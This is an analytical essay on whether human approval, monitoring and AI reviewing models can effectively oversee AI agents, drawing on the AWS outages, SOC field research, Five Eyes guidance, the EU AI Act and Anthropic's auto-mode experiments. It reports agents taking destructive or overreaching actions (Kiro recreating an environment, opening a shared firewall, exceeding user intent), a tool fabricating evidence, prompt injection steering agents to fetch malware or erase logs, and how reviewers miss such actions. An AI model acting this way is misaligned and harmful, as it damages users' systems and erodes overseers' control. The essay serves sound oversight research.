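# Whether direct human oversight can remain effective as AI tools spread through distributed computing

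## What direct human oversight is when software acts across many machines

Direct human oversight means that a named person watches, approves, corrects or stops particular actions of a system while it is in use. Pilots and power-station operators have worked this way with automatic equipment for decades. More recently, people have begun to oversee software built on AI models that writes code, changes settings and sorts security alerts on machines they never see. Security agencies and lawmakers want people to supervise this software, but a growing body of research gives reason to doubt that they can do it well.

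Much of the software runs in distributed systems, which spread computing over many connected machines and services, often owned by different organisations. A shop's website may keep its pages with one cloud provider and take payments through another company, and both depend on shared parts that customers never notice, such as login services and firewalls. Faults spread through those shared parts. In October 2025, a timing error in the automated management of DNS, the internet's address book, erased the address that other programs use to reach a database service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Hall writes in *AI code quality* (2026) that the disruption then spread through AWS. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that the failure lasted 15 hours and disrupted applications including OpenAI's ChatGPT. Hall notes that the published cause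 was a defect in ordinary automation and had nothing to do with AI-written code.

### A failed deployment and a shared firewall rule

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide it wrote with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists an agent's usual parts: the model, external tools and data sources, a memory, and a planning process. The guide's example of a goal is "Minimise downtime for this server". The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and the values to use. Ordinary software then carries out the call, which might read a log file or delete a database.

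Suppose an online retailer releases a new version of its payment service, but the deployment (the step that puts the new version onto live machines) fails. An engineer asks an agent to fix it. The agent first makes tool calls to read the logs and finds that the new version cannot reach its database. A firewall, the filter that controls which machines may exchange traffic, is blocking the connection because its rule does not include the new version's network addresses. The agent then proposes a tool call that widens the rule to admit every address. This would fix the deployment, but the same rule also protects the customer records, the payroll service and a reporting tool that a partner company runs, so the change would open all of them to the internet.

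At this point many agents pause and show a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse the tool call. The engineer sees a line or two of explanation and two buttons. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such prompts blur the distinction between using a system and overseeing it. The engineer wants payments working again and must at the same time judge whether the repair endangers anybody else.

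Someone else may notice the change later. Larger organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), the team that receives security alerts, investigates them and responds. If the engineer clicks "allow", a monitoring tool may raise an alert about the widened rule, and the alert joins a queue that can be too long for the team to read in full. An analyst does alert triage, deciding which alerts are real, which are urgent and which the team can close. A false positive is an alert or block triggered by something harmless. A miss is a dangerous action or event that a human or machine reviewer lets through. An analyst who mistakes the firewall alert for routine maintenance and closes it has made a miss.

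Something close to this happened at AWS in December 2025. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change the system behind a tool that shows customers their cloud costs. According to a Financial Times report that Reuters relayed, the agent set out to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper's sources and Amazon disagree about which safeguard failed. The sources said that the engineers had not required a second person's approval, as Landymore reports in *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*. Amazon answered that Kiro requests authorisation before it acts, and that the engineer involved had wider permissions than usual. Both accounts could be true, since a prompt may have appeared and one person with too much access may have accepted it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones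 that customers use, which suggests that it did not think one person's approval was enough.

### Gates, switches and rules

Engineers and lawyers describe a supervisor as being either in the loop, where an action waits for a person's approval, or on the loop, where the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. People use both phrases loosely, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, try to define them by the person's causal role. Nothing happens without the person in the loop, while the person on the loop can redirect a process that would run without them.

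The two designs produce different results when the engineer is away. If the permission prompt waits for a click, the firewall stays as it was, but if the change goes ahead after sixty seconds unless someone objects, the firewall opens. An older and influential scale of automation puts these designs next to each other, at levels five and six, as though the second were only slightly more automated. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between them, and this example seems to support their view.

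A gate can prevent any harm that the approver recognises, because the action has not yet run. It cannot prevent harm from actions that nobody thought to gate, or harm that the approver cannot see in the request. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a 2026 survey of what agents can and cannot yet do, illustrates the second limit with a user who approves a high-level plan and so cannot catch an error in a low-level value. "Restore the database connection" is a sensible plan, but the danger is in the address range, which is one value in one tool call.

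Gates are also slow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval of each decision as the strongest form of control, but says it turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows and is inherently impossible for an agent that acts across a long task. The claim of impossibility is about right for an agent that works through the night, but too strong for a repair with a dozen tool calls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people should decide at set points, which designers choose by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. The Australian guide takes a similar approach, and Cybersecurity Dive quotes its examples of actions that need a person's approval: "system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records" (network egress is traffic that leaves the network). A firewall rule that several services share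 presumably belongs on the same list.

An engineer on the loop watches the agent's tool calls as they run and can halt the agent. If an operation is slow or has many steps, this can prevent most of the harm. But a firewall change takes effect almost at once, so the engineer usually sees it only afterward and can only try to close the opening before an intruder finds it. Baum and Laux give the extreme case of a car's emergency braking, which is over before anyone could correct it. The engineer also needs some signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones, which is hard to find during an urgent repair, when nearly everything looks unusual.

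Other people write rules beforehand and audit results afterwards, without dealing with individual actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this position "over the loop". (*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses the broader term "human in command" for people who keep final authority over a system.) A rule that forbids agents to touch any firewall setting used by more than one service would have stopped the change while everybody was asleep, but only if somebody had foreseen that kind of change. An audit can catch a change nobody foresaw, but only after it has happened. A reviewer who reads the week's logs on Friday can find the open firewall and correct what the agent will do next week.

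By then the database has been open for days. In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) asks organisations to make sure that they can reverse an agent's actions where necessary, and doing so preserves some of the value of a late discovery. An administrator can close a firewall in seconds but cannot recall customer records that a stranger has already copied. Periodic review makes more sense where delay does little harm, as in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), where tutors read students' past conversations with an AI system and gave feedback on its answers. Review in batches can even prevent harm if the organisation holds the changes back until the review is over. Baum and Laux's criterion is whether a person can act before the change takes effect, however many hours that takes.

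Approval and live monitoring are direct oversight in the sense given at the start, while rule-writing and auditing are not, though the same engineer may do all four in one week. Baum and Laux define an overseer more strictly, as someone on the loop who is ready and able to intervene. For them, a person who clicks "approve" on everything is not overseeing anything, even though the process cannot run without the click. Even under the wider usage, a record of approvals is weak evidence that anyone judged what they were approving.

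### When oversight is effective

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the view that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk. They define a person as effective in oversight if and only if that person meets four conditions.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference. The engineer who can refuse the tool call has it, and so does the analyst who can close the rule again. A person lacks it if their stop button is broken, or if they have a right to object but their office ignores objections.

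*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it. The engineer needs to know that other services share the rule and what the new value would allow. But the partner company's reporting tool may not appear in any inventory the engineer can open.

*Self-control* means that the person can choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles in a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies this requirement to the job as much as to the worker, and calls for stimulating tasks and real autonomy.

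A person has *fitting intentions* when they want to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else's interests. Someone acting in bad faith obviously fails this condition, but an engineer whose manager tracks downtime has a conflicting interest even without any ill will.

On this account, effectiveness comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough. They also hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. On this view, an engineer who approved a permission prompt with no way of knowing that payroll shared the firewall rule would not be responsible for exposing payroll, even if the log listed the engineer under "approved by".

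The four conditions describe a person. For comparing whole arrangements a cruder measure is useful:

share of harm stopped = chance the action reaches a reviewer × chance the reviewer recognises it × chance the reviewer stops it in time

Each chance applies only to the dangerous actions for which the previous step succeeded, and the formula treats all dangerous actions as equally harmful. With invented values, the calculation might be 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Out of 100 dangerous actions, 90 reach a reviewer, who recognises the danger in 45 and stops 36. Of the 64 that go through, 10 never reached a reviewer, 45 reached one who did not recognise the danger, and 9 reached one who recognised it too late.

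Better routing or faster stop buttons would not stop those 45. If every dangerous change reached the reviewer and every recognised one were stopped in time, the share of harm stopped would be 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. With recognition at 0.05, the original arrangement stops 3.6% of the harm, and perfecting the other two factors raises that only to 5%. Because no factor can exceed one, the product cannot exceed the smallest factor.

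The factors also affect each other. The escalation rate is the share of proposed actions that a system sends to a person for a decision. The easy way to make sure that dangerous actions reach a reviewer is to raise this rate until the reviewer sees everything. Suppose this raises the first factor from 0.9 to 1, but the additional harmless requests lower recognition from 0.5 to 0.4. The product falls to 0.32. A low escalation rate is not a problem in itself if the few actions that reach a person include nearly all the dangerous ones.

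The arrangements differ mostly in the last factor. It is close to one at a gate, where the action waits. On the loop it depends on how fast the harm unfolds, and in an audit it is zero for any harm already done. A gate therefore stakes nearly everything on recognition, and three well-known weaknesses affect recognition directly:

- Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The agent's note calls the change "internal only", and the engineer believes it although the rule on the same screen admits every address.
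- Complacency is reduced checking of an automated system that has usually been right, an effect that experimenters have measured in several settings. After forty sound repairs the engineer no longer opens the rule to read it.
- Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that follows many repeated requests for permission. The firewall prompt is the thirtieth of the evening, and it looks like the other twenty-nine.

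People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. One answer is to have people keep making the decisions, at least where a mistake would be serious or permanent, and to give them the time, information and authority to decide well. Another is to hand routine approvals to a reviewing model, an AI model that checks another system's proposed actions in place of a human approver, so that people see only the few cases that need them. The third is to limit what agents can do, so that the agent repairing the payment service cannot open a firewall that payroll depends on, even if no one is watching.

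## The case for keeping security decisions with people

Four arguments support leaving security decisions to people. Analysts know local facts that logs don't record. Attackers adapt to any fixed detector and can mislead an AI tool. A mistaken automatic response can itself cause an outage. Finally, someone has to be accountable for what happens. Each argument has force, but together they support human decisions on consequential or doubtful actions much more strongly than a rule that a person must approve everything.

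### What the logs leave out

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving et al., 2026) gives an unusually close view of the knowledge that analysts have and their tools lack. Two doctoral students spent fourteen months as junior analysts in a large university's SOC. They built an AI agent, the Companion, based on the work they saw there, and for the last four months they let colleagues use it on live tickets, the SOC's records of each alert. They then analysed 108 tickets from six analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced. Three of the six handled 100 of the tickets.

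A typical alert names a suspicious internet address. The Companion looks the address up in threat databases, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, and matches that machine to a device and its owner. It then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. Analysts used to do all this by copying values between browser tabs. The researchers noticed that copying took up much of a shift and judgement took little, so they automated the copying and left the judgement to the analysts. The Companion has read-only access and cannot close a ticket, disable an account or change a firewall, so a bad run wastes time but does no other damage.

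The analysts reused some or all of the Companion's text on 98 of the 108 tickets (91%), but kept its verdict on only 72 (67%) and its recommendation on 74 (69%). On fifteen tickets the Companion returned "uncertain" for traffic that matched a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a private machine reachable from the internet. An unexplained tunnel can be a sign of an intruder. The analysts closed all fifteen as benign because students on this campus often run their own devices and set up tunnels to reach them, a fact that was not in any database the Companion could query.

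In the published counts, the analysts changed the Companion's verdict on 36 tickets, all among the 70 it had marked uncertain or malicious, and 34 of those changes made the verdict milder. This supports sending doubtful and alarming cases to a person. The analysts closed as benign all 38 tickets that the Companion had marked benign, so there is no sign that reviewing those tickets made a difference, though the counts don't show that it was useless either. An intruder's tunnel may look just like a student's, and nobody re-examined the tickets independently, so the analysts and the Companion could have missed the same intrusion.

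The doubt expressed in a draft is also an imperfect signal of which cases need checking. In one draft, the Companion made up a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and an analyst found out only by asking where it came from. In another, the alert cited a malware sample as background, but the Companion treated the sample as though someone had found it on the machine. An analyst needs to check the evidence behind a serious finding even when the draft sounds certain.

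These analysts seem to have wanted such evidence. They took only 1.4% of the SOC's tickets to the Companion in the first four weeks. After the researchers attached screenshots of the pages it had consulted, use rose to 47.9% over the last four weeks, although they changed other things in that period too. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its three main users 30–50% of their time per ticket. That figure relies on the analysts' guesses about how long manual work takes, and one analyst's recorded times don't clearly support it. The analysts also chose which tickets to bring, and the people who built the tool evaluated it.

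Some local knowledge can be written down. The analysts could edit the Companion's standing instructions, and a note that students often run tunnels would presumably have settled most of those fifteen tickets without an analyst's help. But someone would have to notice if the note stopped being true, and an intruder who learned of it could pass off a malicious tunnel as a student's.

### Attackers who learn the rules

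An attacker can study a fixed detector and adjust an attack until it goes undetected. AI agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. They also warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, which helps attackers who publish malicious tools.

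In another of their examples, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through it. Nothing triggers an alert, and the logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under a trusted agent's name.

A human analyst can become suspicious for a reason nobody programmed, and can then telephone the supplier or ask why a payment went out on a Sunday. This is a real advantage, but attackers can learn to get past people, as phishing shows. An approver who reads only the agent's summary of a malicious email may be reading the attacker's version of events. If the approver sees every action, the attacker only has to make the bad request look like the others.

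The argument from adaptation mainly supports giving people time to look for new attack methods, examine a sample of closed alerts and change the rules. It also supports human approval when an agent that has read material from outsiders proposes a serious action, such as a payment or a data transfer. Even then, the approver needs some evidence that did not come through the agent.

### When the response does the damage

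Security tools can isolate a computer, disable an account or block an address to stop an intruder, but a mistaken response may do the damage an attacker intended. Suppose an online retailer's security tool mistakes the rush of customers during a sale for an attack and cuts off the payment service. If the tool had needed permission, anyone who knew about the sale would have refused it.

Waiting for permission has a cost too, because a real intruder keeps working in the meantime. Leaving aside the approver's time and any good actions the approver wrongly refuses, asking is worthwhile when:

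chance the action is wrong × chance the approver recognises the error × harm avoided > expected cost of waiting

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of the tool's decisions to isolate a machine are wrong and that a human approver would catch half of those errors. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs £200 in lost work, asking for approval saves an average of £10 per request, and a few minutes' delay with an intruder on the laptop could easily cost more. If wrongly isolating the payment service costs £200,000, asking saves an average of £10,000, and a short wait for approval probably makes sense. The tool might reasonably isolate the laptop at once and let an analyst reconnect it later. By the same reasoning, searching the logs needs no approval because it interrupts nothing.

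### Amazon's outage and the people who ended it

The AWS outage of October 2025 is a large-scale example that supports the disruption argument, and people ended the outage. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the timing error arose in the software that maintains the addresses of DynamoDB, the database service that failed. One program writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Three independent copies of another program carry out the plans, so that the work continues if one copy fails.

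Late on 19 October, one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, another copy had installed a much newer plan there. The slow copy overwrote that plan with its old one. The faster copy's usual clean-up then deleted the old plan because it was many generations out of date, which emptied the live address record. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every copy from applying a new plan, and operators had to repair it by hand.

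Engineers identified the fault within 50 minutes and restored the records in just over two and a half hours, but other systems had fallen behind by then. The software that manages the physical servers behind AWS's rented computers tried to re-register so many servers at once that its attempts expired before they finished. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this, and its engineers tried several remedies before limiting the incoming work and restarting selected machines.

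Later that morning, automatic health checks began to fail on healthy machines. In response, a protective system took capacity out of service, which left some customers' applications without enough machines to carry their traffic. Engineers switched the protection off at 9:36 am, and the connection errors stopped.

All this is good evidence for employing people who understand a system and can turn off its automation, especially when it fails in a way nobody has planned for. It is much weaker evidence for having people approve routine changes. Services like DynamoDB maintain hundreds of thousands of address records and update them frequently, so nobody could read every change. An approver would probably have passed the changes that caused the failure, because the old plan was valid when the program checked it and deleting obsolete plans was routine. The problem was the order in which these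 events happened. A person's approval can also go out of date if the action runs later than expected.

Recovering from an outage also differs from approving requests. The engineers knew that something was badly wrong and could give one failure their attention for hours, while an approver sees each request among many others, before anything has gone wrong. Success at recovery is therefore weak evidence of how well the same person would do at a permission prompt. Handling routine changes may keep engineers familiar with the system and so help them repair it faster, but the outage is not evidence for or against this.

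AWS turned off the address automation worldwide until it could correct the timing defect and add protections against wrong plans. It also decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes traffic, can remove after failed health checks, and to test recovery from the server-management failure. Its announced changes did not include human approval of each update.

An organisation that relies on people to intervene also has to give them access that doesn't depend on the service that has failed. For about an hour and a half, some AWS customers could not sign in to the console they use to manage their services, and for nearly three hours they could not open a support case.

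### What the security agencies ask for

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* also reserves human approval for consequential actions. Six agencies from the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership produced the guide, and CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced it on 1 May.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to prevent them from moving into riskier work by themselves. They say an agent should never carry out a high-impact action without prior human approval. They also say the system should hold any agent's request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. In one of their examples, a malicious insider tells a patching agent to install an update and, in the same sentence, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions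 allow it, and deleting the logs removes evidence that might later have helped someone discover what else happened.

The agencies want designers or operators, never the agent itself, to decide which actions need approval. This seems right, since an agent that decides when to ask might fail to ask, either by mistake or because an attacker has misled it. The agencies accept agreement among several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and also require a person's approval when the stakes are high. They call human oversight an essential prerequisite, but they do not ask people to approve every action.

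The agencies put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency because they do not think anyone can yet predict how agents will fail. Excessive permissions, unexpected behaviour and connections between systems can combine in ways that testers did not foresee, and testing methods are immature. Agents may also work faster than people can monitor them. If operators can't tell in advance which action will go wrong, they can't count on an approver to catch it, so they need to be able to contain the damage and undo it. This slows work, but a deleted record may be lost permanently, while a company can usually gain efficiency later, once it understands its agents better.

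The guide is expert advice and includes no figures on how often approvers catch dangerous requests. Its advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks is also hard to reconcile with its opening statement that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

### Someone who answers for the decision

When an analyst in the university SOC closes a ticket, the analyst's name goes on the report. Banstola and colleagues point out that the analyst is responsible for the decision even if the AI supplied wrong information. Having a name on the report means a customer or a court has someone to question, and the analyst has a reason to check the AI's output. The analysts were using an experimental tool at their own risk, and the researchers think this made some caution natural. They leave open whether that caution would last if managers formally approved the tool.

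Responsibility is harder to assign when several agents share a task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a payment that goes wrong after one agent plans it, another retrieves the information and a third carries it out. Each agent has a narrow role and the logs are fragmented, so nobody can tell which part caused the error. The agencies ask organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk.

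Requiring a person to approve every step would attach a name to each one, but if that person could not have known of the danger, they would take the blame without having the moral responsibility that Sterz and colleagues describe. Organisations have other ways to make people answerable. A finance director answers for thousands of payments she never saw, because she set the spending limits and chose the checks. Similarly, a named manager can own an agent's permissions and answer for whatever it does unattended. The accountability argument therefore supports having a responsible person behind every action, but it supports individual approval only where the approver has the time and information to make a real decision.

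### What European law requires

The European Union has written human oversight into its AI Act, the 2024 law that places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or put them on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

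- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

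Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. It does not require anyone to approve each output. The closest it comes is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule also allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

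To address automation bias, the AI Act only requires providers to help overseers stay aware of it, and an analyst who knows about the bias can still give in to it at the end of a long shift. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a SOC, for example, the employer, not the software company, decides how many alerts each analyst must read.

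None of this binds anyone yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, but lawmakers postponed them in July. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes it to delays in the technical standards and national bodies needed for compliance.

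Even then, Article 14 will probably not reach most security tools. Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. But recital 55, which guides interpretation of the Act, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes", as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, another law firm.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples of where the line might fall between high-risk AI systems and others. A system that watches an electricity grid's communication networks for intruders and alerts security staff is not high-risk, but one that looks for anomalies in the running of the grid to support decisions such as shutting part of it down is. In a cloud computing centre, an AI system that controls the fire alarms counts as high-risk, while one that manages trouble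 tickets does not. By these examples, the Companion would not be high-risk, and presumably neither would the agent that repairs the retailer's payment service.

The boundary could still change. The Commission's examples come from draft guidelines, on which it was consulting until 23 June, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The grid's security monitor is also excluded only if it runs separately from the equipment that controls the grid. A tool that could cut off a substation in response to an intruder would be harder to classify.

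Connected devices are another uncertain case. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that, in an earlier document, the Commission expected AI security components in such devices to count as high-risk. That expectation may no longer hold, because the July amendment narrowed safety functions to those that prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Even after December 2027, the pressure on most SOCs to keep a person in charge will come from official advice and their employers' own rules.

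## The case for handing routine approvals to a reviewing model

Someone who has to approve hundreds of actions a day, nearly all of them harmless, eventually stops reading them. Supporters of reviewing models would therefore have a model check each action, because repetition doesn't make it less thorough, and leave people to set the rules, handle exceptions and audit the results. They claim that the model lets through fewer dangerous actions than people do in practice, even if it is sometimes wrong. That is an easier standard to meet than the performance of a careful expert, and much of the dispute is about whether to compare the model with that expert or with typical human reviewers.

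Anthropic, an AI company, has acted on this view. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, would start new sessions in "auto mode" on individual and team plans. In this mode, a reviewing model replaces most permission prompts. A later release extended the default to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The view also has supporters outside the company. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), part of its coverage of the Black Hat security conference, points out that companies will soon run thousands of agents.

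The reviewing model compares a proposed action with what the user asked for and with a list of things the agent must not do, then allows or blocks it. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, but it chose a role with full administrative control. The reviewing model detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

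Similarly, a reviewing model might block the proposed rule opening the online retailer's firewall to every address, and the agent could then propose one that admits only the new version's addresses. The engineer might never see a prompt. Firewall changes would still need approval, but from a model instead of the engineer, so the arrangement works only if the model recognises danger more often than the engineer would.

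### How people answer permission prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its March article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These rates don't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

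Users approve only 61% of the plans an agent presents for whole tasks, a much lower rate than for individual commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which may well be true. But plans also give users more to object to. A user can reject a plan because it is clumsy or misses the point, while a request to list the files in a folder gives them little reason to refuse.

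Users' settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. About 62% had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. For many of these users, the realistic alternative to a reviewing model is no review.

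*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, actions had run with automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect on the files clear (some reports had both problems). We can't tell from the reports how often careful approval prevents harm, because prevented incidents are less likely to be reported.

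### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic's main evidence is an experiment in which it hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

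The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the model caught 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat.

Approval fatigue would explain the decline, but the late results may also include more people who were careless from the start, because testers who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the moment of the swap at random.

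Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about five out of every six dangerous commands even early in a session. If real users behave the same way, showing them fewer prompts would help only a little. But such poor results early on may mean that the testers didn't understand the commands or care what happened. In that case, their behavior is a poor guide to how engineers would treat systems they are responsible for.

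A catch rate also means little without a false-positive rate, since a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100% on this test. Anthropic's August article doesn't include the number of harmless commands either side refused. In March, Anthropic reported that the reviewing model blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its employees' work. If that rate held in August, the model did not get its high score by blocking indiscriminately.

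### What the human reviewers added

Anthropic also reports that the model blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the model allowed. The model blocked 937 in all, so testers also blocked the other 137.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Model allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

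Together, the testers and the model caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. The model alone caught 89.0%, so the testers added about 0.6 percentage points. Adding the model would have raised the testers' own catch rate by 76 points.

A second reviewer is most valuable when it fails on different cases from the first. If the testers' errors had been independent of the model's, the testers would have caught about 13.6%, or roughly 16, of the 116 commands the model missed. They caught 6 (5%), presumably because some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and models. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance if the sessions were independent, but the same commands may have appeared in many sessions, which would make the result less certain.

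However, the testers' low catch rate matters more than the overlap. If their errors had been independent of the model's, the combined catch rate would have risen only to about 90.5%. Reviewers who caught half of the model's misses would have raised it to 94.5% and cut the number of dangerous commands that got through from 116 to 58. The calculation shows that these testers added almost nothing to the model, but it doesn't rule out that other reviewers could add more.

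It also assumes that people would review just as carefully alongside a model, but the testers didn't see the model's verdict. Someone who knows that a model has already checked a command may look at it less closely, as older experiments on complacency suggest, or more closely if the model has raised a warning.

### Would careful experts do better?

Anthropic was testing its own product, decided what to measure, and benefits if customers let the agent run longer. The same article says that customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review. None of this makes the counts wrong, but another team might have chosen different commands or people.

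The choice of testers matters a great deal, because someone who doesn't know what a command does can't be expected to refuse it. Anthropic's text calls them "paid professional testers", but Willison (2026) records in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the chart's caption calls them "paid developers". They also had no stake in the code, whereas an engineer who approves the wrong command at work may spend the weekend restoring customer records. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was watching, which may have made them more careful.

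A recent survey gives some reason to doubt that having a stake is enough to make people review actions closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) questioned 203 working developers who use coding agents, many of them on confidential code or live systems. Of the 203, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The types included reading secret files, changing production settings and running destructive commands.

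Developers who read an agent's code carefully were not reliably more careful about its actions. Of the careful code reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven action types. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not.

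These are volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, and a developer who only glances at a familiar command may judge it correctly. Still, the results make it hard to assume that the people with the most to lose are reading their prompts. In one encouraging exception, Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, line-by-line records of code changes, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review.

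The experiment did not include careful experts, meaning people who knew the system, had time to investigate and would be accountable for the outcome. In March, Anthropic said that switching to the reviewing model was "arguably a regression" for someone who already approves every action carefully. The August article still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice seems sensible, but the experiment did not test it.

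### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm meant something on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

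These percentages come from real users working on real code, which partly answers the complaint about testers with nothing at stake. But they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and the two modes may attract flags at different rates. If each mode had 10,000 sessions, 20 of them with severe harm, and the pipeline flagged all 20 in each mode but flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto-mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though harm was equally common. Auto-mode sessions run longer, so they have more chances to be flagged. Nobody outside the company can tell how much this matters without the number of sessions behind each percentage.

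Users also chose their own mode. Those who kept manual approval may have worked on more dangerous systems, which would make manual approval look worse than it is, or they may have been more cautious, which would make it look better. A model assigned the grades, with no reported human check. If that model misses the same kinds of harm as the reviewing model, it will undercount the harm that the reviewing model let through.

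The session data are therefore consistent with the experiment but do not independently confirm it. A trial that randomly assigned users to one mode or the other and counted harm across all their sessions would be much more persuasive.

### How often reviewing models miss

The model's 11% miss rate in the August experiment applies to clearly dangerous commands. Many actions are dangerous only because the user didn't want them, and these are harder to judge. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its reviewing model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

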